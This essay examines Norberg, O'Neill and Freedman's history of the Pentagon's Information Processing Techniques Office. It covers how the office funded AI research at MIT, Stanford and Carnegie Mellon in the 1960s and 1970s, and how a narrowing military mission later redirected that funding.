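# Norberg and O'Neill's history of the Pentagon's computing office as a model for funding AI research

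## The book, its authors and the office it describes

*Transforming Computer Technology* (1996), by Arthur Norberg, Judy O'Neill and Kerry Freedman, is a history of the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), a small Pentagon office that funded computing research from 1962 to 1986. IPTO belonged to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972), the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of a later DARPA program, IPTO was a main source of money for US computer research through most of the 1960s and 1970s. IPTO's contractors built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, and did much of the early work in artificial intelligence.

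### Why the Pentagon wanted a computing office

ARPA was created in response to alarm over Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. According to Russell (2001), in *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*, President Eisenhower set the agency up early in 1958, outside the Army, Navy and Air Force, partly to balance their competing claims on space and missile research. ARPA took up computing three years later, after President Kennedy asked Congress in March 1961 to fund better command and control, the system commanders use to gather information and direct their forces. He wanted it "more flexible, more selective, more deliberate" and always under civilian authority.

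Another, more mundane reason was that the Air Force had a large computer it no longer needed, a spare for its SAGE air-defense system. Its main software contractor, the System Development Corporation, also had too little work for its staff. In June 1961 the Defense Department gave ARPA the computer, the contractor and $5.8 million, and told it to study command and control.

Jack Ruina, then ARPA's director, hired J. C. R. Licklider to run the program. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked at MIT and at the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, arrived in October 1962 (Russell puts the hiring in 1961). At the time, most people who used computers handed in a batch of work and came back later for the results. Licklider came to ARPA wanting to promote interactive computing, in which a person sits at a terminal and the machine responds at once. He told the Pentagon that command and control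 depended on it, and later insisted that he had meant this and was not just looking for money.

He soon turned from the surplus computer to the universities. He planned to find the best academic computing groups and write contracts with them, three or four large ones and many small ones. The groups with large contracts became "centers of excellence", which IPTO funded broadly and for years so that each had enough people and machines to lead a field. Roland and Shiman count eight of these centers. This kind of support is usually called block funding, meaning money for a broad area of work that the laboratory divides up itself. IPTO's contracts with MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon are the main examples.

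The office was tiny. Roland and Shiman describe a staff of a director, a few program managers, an administrator and one or two secretaries. Program managers choose, fund and follow research projects, and usually come from the research field to serve for a few years. IPTO left the contracting paperwork to private firms near Washington and to other parts of the Defense Department. In the late 1960s, its Pentagon staff consisted of its director, Robert Taylor, and a secretary, with about $19 million to spend. Even in early 1983, the office had only six technical officers.

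The computing office was a small part of ARPA. Russell, citing Norberg and O'Neill, puts its 1963 budget at about $12 million, less than 5 percent of the agency's total. A program that small could grow for years without drawing much attention from the generals or Congress, which may have helped it as much as any management practice did.

The directors were these, mostly as SNAC's *United States. Department of Defense. Information Processing Techniques Office*, an entry in a catalogue of archival records, dates them:

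| Director | In office |
|---|---|
| J. C. R. Licklider | October 1962 to July 1964 |
| Ivan Sutherland | July 1964 to June 1966 |
| Robert Taylor | June 1966 to March 1969 |
| Lawrence Roberts | March 1969 to September 1973 |
| Allan Blue (acting) | 1974 |
| J. C. R. Licklider (again) | January 1974 to August 1975 |
| David Russell | September 1975 to August 1979 |
| Robert Kahn | August 1979 to September 1985 |
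| Saul Amarel | September 1985 to June 1986 |

The catalogue dates the start of both the office and Licklider's first term to 1964, when ARPA split an older office for behavioral science and command-and-control research in two. Most histories, including Norberg and O'Neill's, use 1962. The book ends in June 1986, when DARPA merged IPTO with its Engineering Applications Office.

### From contract report to book

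Norberg directed the Charles Babbage Institute, a research center and archive for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota. In fall 1988 the institute reported in its newsletter that its staff had begun exploring the history of AI and of time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at the same time. They were considering a project on the government's part in both (Charles Babbage Institute, 1988). The project began that November as a two-year study of IPTO. The institute soon added a companion study of the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science, hoping to compare how the two agencies supported computing (Charles Babbage Institute, 1989).

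The project was planned for two years but took four. William Aspray, the associate director, recorded several of the early interviews and then left in mid-1989 to run another history center. O'Neill joined in January 1991 and worked on IPTO nearly full time. Norberg spent half his time on it, and Freedman, a Minnesota professor, wrote the case study on graphics. The Charles Babbage Institute (1991) reported that by the end of June 1991 they had more than 350 pages, including drafts on time-sharing, networks and graphics. They had not yet written the fourth case study, on AI. Norberg spent three days that June interviewing Allen Newell, the AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, and went to Stanford in December to interview Terry Winograd, who had worked on getting computers to understand English.

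Norberg and O'Neill (1992), *A History of the Information Processing Techniques Office*, is a 380-page report that went to the Defense Department in October 1992. The institute already planned to revise it for publication, and Norberg kept interviewing. In September 1993 he spoke with Robert S. Cooper, a former DARPA director, for the *Robert S. Cooper Interview* (1993). Johns Hopkins University Press published the book in 1996.

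In the book's first sentence, Norberg, O'Neill and Freedman distinguish it from the report they had written under a Defense Department contract, with money that came through a NASA research grant and a subcontract. The distinction matters only somewhat for judging the book's independence. A university press published the book, but the same people wrote both works, largely from research that the Pentagon had paid for.

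### Contents and thesis

The book has an introduction and six chapters. The first chapter, "Managing for Technological Innovation", describes how the office worked. Four case studies follow: time-sharing, interactive computer graphics, packet-switching networks (which split messages into small pieces and send them separately) and AI, in "The Search for Intelligent Systems". The AI chapter, which may have been drafted last, is the longest, at about sixty pages. The sixth chapter, "Serving the Department of Defense and the Nation", covers what the military and the country got for the money.

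Norberg set out the argument in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* (1997), a year after the book was published. He wrote that IPTO succeeded largely because it recruited able members of the research community and gave them unusual freedom to promote research, seek advice and run the office as they saw fit. These recruits approved projects quickly, designed, funded and monitored them, and helped to spread the results. The Defense Department's large budgets allowed them to support risky work for a long time.

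Discussions of research policy have since named parts of this account. Patient funding is support that continues for many years before anyone expects usable results. Mission-linked funding is research money that the funder justifies by its own practical task, in this case command and control. The whole approach became known as the "ARPA model". *Funding Breakthrough Research*, by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, defines that model by two elements: a flexible organization, and program directors with real authority to design programs, pick projects and manage them actively. This definition covers most of Norberg's list but does not include long-term support.

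In Norberg's account, the directors had latitude only "within the context of DARPA's mission", a condition that admirers of the office can easily miss. He writes that they aimed their programs at "specific objectives" and did not set out to fund computing research in general. The ARPANET, for example, had a specific objective. IPTO was paying for expensive computers at many sites, and its staff designed the network so that researchers could share machines and results.

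Elsewhere, "specific" overstates how narrow the office's aims were. In its summary of the 1992 report, the Charles Babbage Institute (1992) gives those aims as computer systems that would be more capable, flexible, intelligent and interactive. Researchers on nearly any computing project of the 1960s could have claimed that it served one of these aims. The aims ruled out some things but left a director plenty of room, so Norberg's sentence is probably about the office's having a purpose more than about that purpose being narrow.

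The institute's summary is more careful about how much the office caused than the office's reputation would suggest. According to the summary, the advances in networking, AI, graphics and chip design "might have happened anyway", but IPTO determined their specific character, their timing, the setting in which people did the research and how they used it. The historians deliberately chose the phrase "leading role" for this reason.

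That claim is defensible, but the study's design limits how far it can go. Norberg and his colleagues picked four fields that they describe as significant developments, then asked what IPTO had done for each. According to Roland and Shiman, most of the ideas the office backed failed, and the few that succeeded made up for the rest. A history of four fields that mattered can show in detail how a success came about, but not how often the office succeeded or whether another funder with the same money would have succeeded more often. The comparison with the National Science Foundation could have helped, but it belonged to the other study.

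### Reception

The book won a 1997 award for professional and scholarly publishing in computer science, according to the listing for its 2000 paperback edition. *Science* reviewed it in December 1996, and Paul Ceruzzi (1998), who wrote a general history of computing, reviewed it in *Technology and Culture*.

Other historians of the same subject relied on the book. Russell draws on it for Kennedy's message to Congress and for the 1963 budget, and he lists Norberg and O'Neill among the "admirers" of the ARPA approach. The label seems fair, since the institute's summary calls IPTO's way of funding research "dynamic, highly-effective, well-respected, and insightful", which is warm praise from historians whom the department had hired.

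Roland and Shiman call the book the "prequel" to their own, but they are less enthusiastic about the office than Norberg and O'Neill are. IPTO usually filled its vacancies by inviting people from the circle that already held its contracts and sat on its panels. Roland and Shiman report the objection that this kept other views of the field from being heard. Norberg sees the people hired this way as able members of the research community, though a critic could say the office was closed to outsiders.

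Haigh (2010), in the survey *The History of Information Technology*, separates "internalist" histories, which follow important inventions along a path of progress, from "externalist" ones, which tie a technical field to larger political or social change. The four case studies at the center of Norberg and O'Neill's book follow the internalist pattern, although Norberg was a professional historian and the last chapter takes a wider view. Haigh adds that either approach can produce good or bad history.

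### Interviews and missing files

The interviews are the book's most distinctive source. SNAC lists recordings with 35 people in connection with IPTO, nearly all from the institute's study. They include every director in the table above except David Russell, and four men who had run ARPA. Most of the others had worked on IPTO contracts, among them Newell, Winograd and the AI researchers John McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum. Few of the 35 came from outside ARPA and its contractors.

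Such witnesses can explain things that files seldom record, like why a director trusted one laboratory over another or how a proposal was approved in a few weeks. They are less reliable about their own failings. Roland and Shiman write that program managers were, "by their own accounts", ruthless about dropping bad projects. Roland and Shiman also found it surprising that so little criticism of the office had surfaced, given that the appearance of a conflict of interest was common there. Licklider, for example, apparently reviewed MIT's proposal for a large computing project by himself and later returned to MIT to direct the project.

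Roland and Shiman later drew on the same testimony, using eighteen interviews from the institute's collection alongside dozens they conducted themselves. Where the two books agree about IPTO's early years, the agreement may come from shared witnesses.

It is unclear how many of the agency's own records Norberg and O'Neill saw. Their project left research files at the institute that cover 1960 to 1989, and the National Archives holds program, project and administrative records from IPTO. The experience of Roland and Shiman suggests that a Defense Department contract did not guarantee access to the rest. DARPA commissioned their study and promised them free access to its records. No one explicitly refused them a file that DARPA controlled, but they never got complete access. They found more and better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees. Many other papers no longer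 exist. When DARPA moved offices in the early 1990s, the staff of IPTO's successor ignored repeated warnings to pack, and most of a roomful of boxed records was lost.

Documents are not always more reliable than interviews, either. Roland and Shiman once asked the veterans on their advisory board to name one document from the program under study that a historian could take at face value, and nobody could. When the two finally pieced together a trail of documents, it matched their reading of the interviews fairly closely. That offers some reassurance about a history like Norberg and O'Neill's, at least on who did what and when, but less about the book's main claim that freedom, speed and long support produced the results. The people best placed to testify to that claim had enjoyed the freedom or spent the money, so they had good reason to believe it.

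## How IPTO paid for AI research at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon

Under IPTO's block funding, each AI laboratory chose its own problems, people and machines. A project grant, the National Science Foundation's usual form of support, instead pays for one piece of work that a researcher has proposed, after outside scientists score the proposal. An ordinary defense contract requires a supplier to deliver a specified product. IPTO's agreements were legally contracts, but they required little of the laboratories beyond research in the agreed area and some reports.

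Historians later called these contracts "block grants". William Aspray used the phrase about MIT's money in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), while McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, spoke of contracts. The contracts varied in length, and Carnegie's ran for three years, with IPTO adding another year annually.

### From a visit to a contract

An IPTO award could begin with a visit from the director. Edward Feigenbaum was a young assistant professor at Berkeley, "barely visible above the surface", when Licklider came to ask him to start an AI project. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), Feigenbaum guessed that Licklider had heard of him from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had taught him at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, which became Carnegie Mellon University in 1967.

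Then the researcher wrote a proposal. Feigenbaum's proposals were short statements of what his group thought was important and roughly how they would do it, "little more than a handshake". He showed drafts to the office first, and its staff might suggest changes that would help with ARPA's management, but the technical content was all his group's. Licklider, however, said in Aspray and Norberg's *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988) that he had practically written some proposals himself, because he could not convince the researchers that they needed milestones.

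The office did not rely on outside reviewers. When Licklider hesitated over McCarthy's first request, McCarthy suggested sending it out for review. Licklider did not, but eventually gave him a small contract. Decisions could be very fast. According to the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991), Licklider had six weeks to spend the money that became Carnegie's first award.

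Another government office then handled the contract as agent. Often this was one of the military's research offices, and Licklider could tell his superiors that the Navy's or the Air Force's office was making sure researchers wrote their progress reports. The amount of bureaucracy a laboratory faced depended on its agent. McCarthy liked the Defense Supply Service in Washington, which he supposed normally bought supplies such as pencils, because it never asked him any questions. A later Navy agent wanted to know all about his trips. Roland and Shiman, who had their own troubles with DARPA's contracting in the 1990s, concluded that the agency stayed lean by contracting out its bureaucracy.

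Once the money arrived, the head of the laboratory divided it. McCarthy said that ARPA never gave him everything he asked for, but it never told him what to leave out. Feigenbaum could switch halfway through the year to a problem his proposal had never mentioned, and nobody would object.

The researchers reported to the office and to each other at meetings of principal investigators, the people in charge of the contracts. In the early years, 20 or 30 of them spent a few days in a room talking about science. Feigenbaum thought these were the best conferences of the year. The meetings also helped ARPA's staff plan the next year or two of projects, so the people who received the money had a say in where it went next.

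IPTO mostly chose people at the AI laboratories and left them alone. Newell could not remember Licklider ever coming to Carnegie, and said that his group got no technical direction from ARPA in the 1960s. Feigenbaum hardly saw Licklider or Sutherland. This does not fit well with the "ARPA model", which includes active management by program directors. But IPTO did manage some of its work actively. Licklider pushed hard on time-sharing, and Newell remembered the office pressing the System Development Corporation in particular.

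### MIT and Project MAC

The military was already paying for AI at MIT on easy terms before IPTO existed. Jerome Wiesner ran MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, which had an open-ended contract with the armed services. In 1957 or 1958 (accounts differ), McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, both assistant professors, met him in a hallway and told him they wanted an AI laboratory. They asked for a room, two programmers and a keypunch machine. Wiesner agreed, and asked them to supervise six mathematics students his laboratory had promised to support but did not know what to do with.

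IPTO did much the same with far more money. Project MAC, its large time-sharing project at MIT, started in 1963. Robert Fano, the MIT professor who wrote the proposal, said it began with a handshake between him and Licklider. McCarthy had heard that Licklider virtually forced the project on MIT, though he admitted that Fano told it differently.

Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he let MIT decide which research groups to include, as long as AI, time-sharing and graphics were among them. He wanted good people, a summer study that would draw in researchers from across the industry, and a proposal impressive enough to show around the Pentagon. He also wanted MIT's researchers to take time off from their own work to help him plan the field, but he kept that condition out of the written proposal.

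Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of federal support for computing. That is roughly $770,000 a year. Feigenbaum recalled that a typical National Science Foundation grant at the time was $25,000 or $35,000.

The AI group used some of its freedom to resist time-sharing, the main purpose of Project MAC. Its programmers were used to having a whole machine to themselves. When the group got its own computer, a PDP-6 from the Digital Equipment Corporation, McCarthy said that some of them threatened to destroy it if anyone set it up for time-sharing. They eventually wrote their own time-sharing system and called it "incompatible", a joke about the "compatible" system that Project MAC used. The group never got along well with the project's managers,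 and it later separated from the project.

### Stanford's two contracts

McCarthy moved to Stanford in the fall of 1962. The Digital Equipment Corporation more or less gave him a PDP-1, a small computer, and he applied to Licklider for money. He told the Charles Babbage Institute that Licklider was "sort of mad" at him and said they had been too close at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, where McCarthy had been a consultant. The contract that followed paid mainly for students. McCarthy thought the most interesting result was Raj Reddy's thesis on speech recognition.

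McCarthy soon wanted a bigger machine. He planned to write programs that reasoned in formal logic, which needed a large memory, and he also wanted to build robots. After Sutherland replaced Licklider in 1964, McCarthy applied for a PDP-6, which he estimated cost about as much as 30 person-years of work. He proposed to have a robot assemble an electronics kit within a couple of years, and later admitted that he had not seen how hard this would be. IPTO increased Stanford's allocation in 1965. The National Research Council reports that the increase paid for better computing and five major team projects, but does not give the amount.

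Stanford contributed a building five miles from campus that a telephone company had nearly finished and then abandoned. McCarthy announced the laboratory and appointed himself director, with little involvement from his department.

Feigenbaum arrived in January 1965, and his IPTO money moved with him from Berkeley without a break. His project was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data and became the first "expert system", a program that imitates a specialist's judgment. IPTO first funded it under McCarthy's contract. Feigenbaum later asked Robert Taylor, then IPTO's director, for a contract of his own, and Taylor split the money in two. Feigenbaum's budget was smaller than McCarthy's. During his second term, in the mid-1970s, Licklider told Feigenbaum that he was asking for half of what he should. Feigenbaum remembered the budget going from about $200,000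 to $400,000 and eventually to $800,000.

It is not clear whether IPTO itself considered Stanford a center of excellence. The National Research Council counts it as the third one in AI, after MIT and Carnegie. McCarthy said his contract covered only AI, and thought that Feigenbaum had once tried to get the broader status and failed. Feigenbaum said the funding worked like center-of-excellence funding, even though nobody at Stanford called it that. Because the contract covered only AI, McCarthy's group had no obligation to publish anything about the time-sharing system it had to build for its work, and some of the system's innovations were lost.

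The exact wording of these recollections may not be reliable. After reading the transcript of his interview, McCarthy (1990) wrote to Norberg that it had very few errors but that some of them changed the meaning.

### Carnegie's common pot

AI research at Carnegie started in the business school, the Graduate School of Industrial Administration, where Simon was a professor. He and Newell studied how people make decisions and solve problems. By 1956, they and the programmer Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic and which many people regard as the first successful AI program. The Air Force paid for nearly all of that work through the RAND Corporation, its think tank in California.

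Carnegie got IPTO's money without Newell asking for it. In 1962 Licklider had $300,000 left at the end of a budget year. He wrote to Bert Green, the head of Carnegie's psychology department, whom he knew well, and offered Carnegie the money if Green would send him a letter. Green's letter said something about research in information processing, and Licklider accepted it. Norberg, who was interviewing Newell, thought the sum might have been the first part of a larger award of more than $1 million, but Newell was not sure.

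Norberg also asked what they had done with the money. "I don't know... support people... just spend it," Newell said. They already had research under way and students to pay, and they carried on. The loose arrangement suited the researchers very well, but it makes the results hard to judge, because even Newell, one of the two men in charge of the money, could not say what it had paid for.

A fuller proposal followed about a year later, and in 1964 Newell wrote a long one arguing that Carnegie should be a center of excellence. He told the Charles Babbage Institute that he thought the rolling three-year contract began then, and called it the greatest funding arrangement he had ever heard of. Each year the researchers had to describe only the newly added year, which was three years off, so they could say very little about it. Newell recalled funding of about $1.5 million a year in the late 1960s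 and $1.8 million around 1970. By then, pressure from the Vietnam War had ended the three-year arrangement.

Carnegie made its computer science group a department in 1965 and had no separate AI laboratory. IPTO's money supported every member of the computer science faculty, including the theorists, and students drew on a shared fund, so they could work with whomever they liked. ARPA also agreed to pay 55 percent of the computation center's whole budget and Carnegie 45 percent, so that nobody had to work out who had used what. The department had so much money that it gave other parts of the university the $250,000 a year for research included in a gift from the Mellon family's foundations.

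Around 1970, Newell's colleagues at Carnegie Mellon began building C.mmp, a computer made of many small ones working together, and paid for it out of their existing ARPA funds. They had not told Lawrence Roberts, IPTO's director, who was furious when he found out. Newell's view was "that's our money now to go do what we want with", though he added that ARPA would have had every right to discuss the machine if the group had asked for extra money. His remark shows how Carnegie Mellon understood block funding, but IPTO may not have agreed.

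Years of support did not make the department secure, either. Several of its theorists left in the late 1960s, and then Alan Perlis, who had run it with Newell, announced he was leaving for Yale. By early 1971 it had only about seven faculty members.

### What the money built

The most obvious result of IPTO's funding was better access to computers. Before IPTO, as McCarthy remembered it, AI projects at IBM, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Argonne National Laboratory had two or three people each and no computers of their own. By the late 1960s, his laboratory at Stanford and the one at MIT each had a large machine that they could program around the clock.

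IPTO also paid to train researchers. Fano told Aspray that in the early years the office had considered this one of its most important missions. The National Research Council reports that enrollment at each of the AI centers grew rapidly in the first decade. Some of the money went to researchers outside AI. McCarthy used it to support Donald Knuth and Robert Floyd, two leading figures in the theory of computing, for their first year at Stanford.

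The machines and students that IPTO funded made AI a discipline, with its own professors, laboratories and doctoral programs. Newell wrote in 1984 that nothing like ARPA's effort "had been in our wildest imaginings".

It is less certain what made the difference, but for work that needed a $1 million computer, scale probably mattered more than freedom. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, a history of AI in those decades, argues that ARPA's essential contribution was to give researchers free rein. But Newell and McCarthy already had free rein before 1962. At RAND, Newell's boss told him on his first day that he had bought all of Newell's time for the year and was giving it back. The National Institute of Mental Health also gave Newell and Simon $300,000 or more a year for seven or eight years, which they could spend as freely as ARPA's money. IPTO's money mostly changed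 the scale of the work. Newell said that after it came, he and his colleagues went on doing the same research, only with more students and more faculty.

### Insiders and outsiders

Feigenbaum admired the office for caring only about excellence, but he knew that people outside its circle said there was an "in" group and an "out" group, and that students of Newell, Simon, Minsky or Fano were in. If Licklider did find Feigenbaum through his teachers, his own career gives the outsiders' claim some support.

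The office recruited from the same circle. Sutherland and Roberts had been graduate students together at MIT. Cordell Green, who managed ARPA's AI program for a time, was a former Stanford student and returned there afterward. Taylor was the exception, having come from NASA without a doctorate or a background in computer science. According to Feigenbaum, the researchers found this odd and calmed down only when Roberts joined the office as chief scientist. Their reaction suggests that the contractors expected the office to choose its leaders from among people like themselves. Licklider gave a more practical reason for the narrow recruitment, which was that there were few candidates because most of his colleagues preferred doing research with government money to handing it out in Washington.

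Licklider took some care over conflicts of interest. He refused to fund Bolt, Beranek and Newman, and told a founder who complained to deal with the ARPA director's office instead. His hesitation over McCarthy's request may have come from the same worry. Yet Minsky and McCarthy, who had both been his consultants at the company, got money. He was less careful about MIT, where he had taught for most of the 1950s. Sutherland, only recently out of MIT, approved McCarthy's large laboratory. There is no sign that either man gained personally from these awards, and in so small a field anyone who could judge the proposals would have known the applicants. One or two outside reviewers would still have been an easy safeguard, and McCarthy had offered Licklider outside review.

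Feigenbaum thought outside review would have done harm. He had served on an advisory board at the National Science Foundation, where reviewers scored proposals from one (best) to five. In settled sciences, the winning proposals averaged about 1.2. In computer science, some reviewers would call a proposal excellent and others terrible, so nearly all proposals averaged about three. If that is right, a single well-informed director could back an unusual idea that a panel would have rejected because its scores were mixed.

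His own funding is evidence against overstating this point. The National Institutes of Health, which relied heavily on peer review, gave his group more money over the years than ARPA did, though each renewal took about half a year of work.

Backing people on trust could also fail badly. In the 1960s Newell sat on a National Institutes of Health committee that, as he remembered it, gave $30 million to a group from Lincoln Laboratory to develop computers for biology. He called this "the ARPA style of doing things". The group's members could not get along, and the venture collapsed within two or three years.

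Some good AI researchers worked without IPTO's money. McCarthy named the University of Texas at Austin and Argonne, where J. Alan Robinson and Larry Wos worked on programs that prove theorems. Robinson's method, resolution, became a standard tool of automated reasoning. Researchers could evidently do important AI work without IPTO, at least when it needed little equipment. But IPTO may have made it harder for them to find money elsewhere. The Office of Naval Research had been one of the few other agencies willing to pay for AI, and Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that officials could point to ARPA's budget as a reason not to give that office more for computing.

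The director's knowledge also limited what the office funded. Licklider turned down a mathematical proposal that he was fairly sure was very good, because he could not tell whether it was original and did not want to take on too many things he did not know well. He tried to help the applicant find money elsewhere.

Critics might most expect neural networks to be among the ideas that lost out. These programs, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, are the basis of today's AI, but the three laboratories mostly worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and rules. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks before turning to other methods. McCarthy took up robotics partly because he was dissatisfied with the pattern recognition of the 1950s, which sorted objects into classes without describing them. Both men therefore had their own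 reasons to look elsewhere. Pattern recognition was also among the topics that Licklider and his immediate successors supported, according to a list by Norberg and O'Neill that the National Research Council quotes.

None of this settles whether IPTO held neural networks back. Showing that it did would require evidence that the office refused promising proposals, and some reason to think that more money would have produced results on 1960s computers. Refusals may be hard to trace. Licklider had an Army or Air Force colonel on his staff who listened to most of the people who came asking for money, and by his estimate only one in 30 or 40 had anything worth funding. Aspray told McCarthy that ARPA's records for 25 years filled 56 cartons.

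## What the military mission did to AI research

IPTO's funding was tied to a military mission, and how much this limited AI research depended on how broadly people read the mission. IPTO started with a broad reading, under which a general advance in computing counted as a military benefit because the armed forces would sooner or later use it. By 1975 it was under heavy pressure to adopt a narrow reading, under which each project needed its own military use and preferably a Pentagon office that wanted it.

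### The broad mission

According to the National Research Council, Licklider argued in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. He did not ask the AI laboratories to build such a system. The categories he funded, such as problem solving and language processing, were broad enough that McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their work as having no immediate applications for the first 10 to 15 years.

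Eric Gilliam, in an essay on DARPA for the Good Science Project, quotes Norberg and O'Neill's book as saying that the early directors sought "A contribution to the country which included a contribution to the military." In this description, the military benefit was part of a larger benefit to the country. Norberg also wrote that IPTO chose its programs to remove bottlenecks in command and control. The two statements are compatible if the bottleneck was the computer itself, which was hard to use and could do little besides arithmetic.

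A broad justification for research could cause trouble later if someone took it literally. In 1966 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organization, set up an AI center to develop "automatons" that could gather and send information in a "hostile environment". It built the robot Shakey, which required basic research on planning, language and machine vision. Some of that research has lasted, including the STRIPS planning system. But according to the National Research Council, the funder's expectations changed, and SRI drew substantial criticism despite these achievements.

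### How the mission narrowed

Lawrence Roberts, who became IPTO's director in 1969, gave AI a formal program with its own subprograms and budget line. Much of the AI money had previously been part of larger projects, such as Project MAC at MIT. Pentagon officials and Congress could question a separate line more easily. The three main laboratories lost little money, but they had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results.

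The narrow reading became law on November 19 of that year. The Mansfield Amendment, Section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969), barred the Defense Department from paying for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in *Communications of the ACM*, dates this law to 1973 and connects it with ARPA's change of name, but the statute is from 1969. It was also narrower than its reputation suggests, since it covered only money that the same act authorized for fiscal year 1970. *1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research To Specific Military Functions*, a report to Mansfield from GAO, Congress's auditor, describes the same limit. The next year's act, *Public Law 91-441* (1970), had a looser test, at least for research that defense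 contractors chose themselves and billed to the government. That work needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

The strict wording had lasting effects, though it may have been short-lived. The National Research Council reports that the military quickly cut some of its basic research and that several of its computer science programs moved to the National Science Foundation. Members of Congress began to ask about AI research, particularly programs that played chess and checkers. Roberts and his successors had to justify AI research by its immediate usefulness to the military.

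A scientific objection followed in 1973 from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked to survey the field. He was skeptical of most of it, especially robotics. Haigh writes that the survey was meant to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI center in Britain. In the United States, the Defense Department responded with its own panel, the American Study Group, which included some of the field's major researchers and raised some of the same questions.

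Historians and participants disagree about how much this mattered in America. The National Research Council, citing work by James Fleck, reports that the two reviews led ARPA to move money out of robotics, which hurt SRI. Saul Amarel, who later directed IPTO, said of Lighthill's report that "it didn't affect this country". Amarel was probably closer to the truth about the report itself, because when Licklider explained to the laboratories in 1975 why ARPA had turned against open-ended AI research, he pointed to complaints from inside the Pentagon and did not mention Lighthill.

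### The messages of 1975

Licklider gave his explanation in a long message to McCarthy, Newell and other leaders in AI, sent on April 2, 1975, near the end of his second term. George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA, had recently become ARPA's director. The message survives in a file from McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, along with a short note from David Russell (1975) about Stanford's latest proposal. Russell became IPTO's director that September.

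According to Licklider's message, ARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research over more than ten years, and Heilmeier naturally wanted to know what national defense had gained from it. Most people in the department who were asked this answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". IPTO replied that AI research had produced basic programming techniques, a large part of time-sharing, and expert programs such as DENDRAL. Licklider thought the administrators were really asking, "where are the intelligent weapon systems?"

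Heilmeier's list of useful work for IPTO included getting computers to read Morse code through noise, pick out key words in speech and help with sonar. Licklider's list included systems to guide poorly trained mechanics through the repair of complex equipment and to interpret photographs automatically. Nearly everything on both lists had a military use, so they were closer than Licklider's alarm would suggest. The two men disagreed mainly about timing. Heilmeier wanted to know who in the department needed a technology and would fund it now, while Licklider wanted to develop new methods first and expected the large military benefits to come from those.

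Before Licklider finished writing, he received definite instructions. ARPA would stop funding AI as open-ended research and redirect most of the work toward testing whether AI could meet real defense needs. It wanted the National Science Foundation or another agency to take over the basic research, or at least pay a fairer share. During the transition, some contracts would run for only about six more months.

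Licklider defended the old arrangement but admitted that IPTO had always had weak connections with the rest of the department. He proposed bringing in companies and military laboratories to put the universities' results to use, and wrote that basic science could not get along "playing so much to itself". Because Licklider had set up the office's way of working, his admissions are better evidence of a real weakness than Heilmeier's complaints.

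By August, an IPTO official had told McCarthy that Stanford's new proposal asked for far more money than was available. Headquarters was also unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, because understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems". A decade earlier, IPTO had bought McCarthy his first large computer, which he wanted for formal reasoning.

### A redirection, not a collapse

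Haigh disputes the claim, common in popular histories, that the years from 1974 to 1980 were the first "AI winter", when money and confidence dwindled. The evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART's membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978, or about one in every eleven ACM members. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978.

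Society membership is evidence of interest in AI, but weak evidence about funding. Licklider's message about funding also fits a redirection better than a collapse. He reported that ARPA would keep the overall AI budget level for the time being, although the same sum now had to cover applications as well. A level budget was still a cut in real terms because inflation was high in the mid-1970s.

Haigh suggests that the elite laboratories felt the slowdown most. Their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so the field came to remember the decade as they had experienced it. IPTO's block funding had given a few groups most of the money on easy terms, so they had the most to lose when one agency changed its policy.

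### Speech recognition as a test of patience

Speech recognition is an example of how the narrower mission affected a project that needed a long time. In 1971 Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research program against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Its chairman, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had publicly attacked researchers who thought flexible recognition of continuous speech was possible. Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, recommended aiming for 1,000 words on a narrow subject, with only a few speakers and no background noise.

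Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to follow this with another five-year project. The National Research Council names Carnegie Mellon, SRI, Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman as the main contractors. After five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, Harpy and Hearsay, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated one. Nobody tested the system that SRI and the System Development Corporation had built together.

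Harpy came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them, but this is uncertain because nobody had worked out the details of the tests when the program began. Some researchers and DARPA managers concluded the program had failed, and DARPA ended it without paying for the second five years. Licklider later said the project "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a conspicuously good device. He also thought it had been too early to push for a working system.

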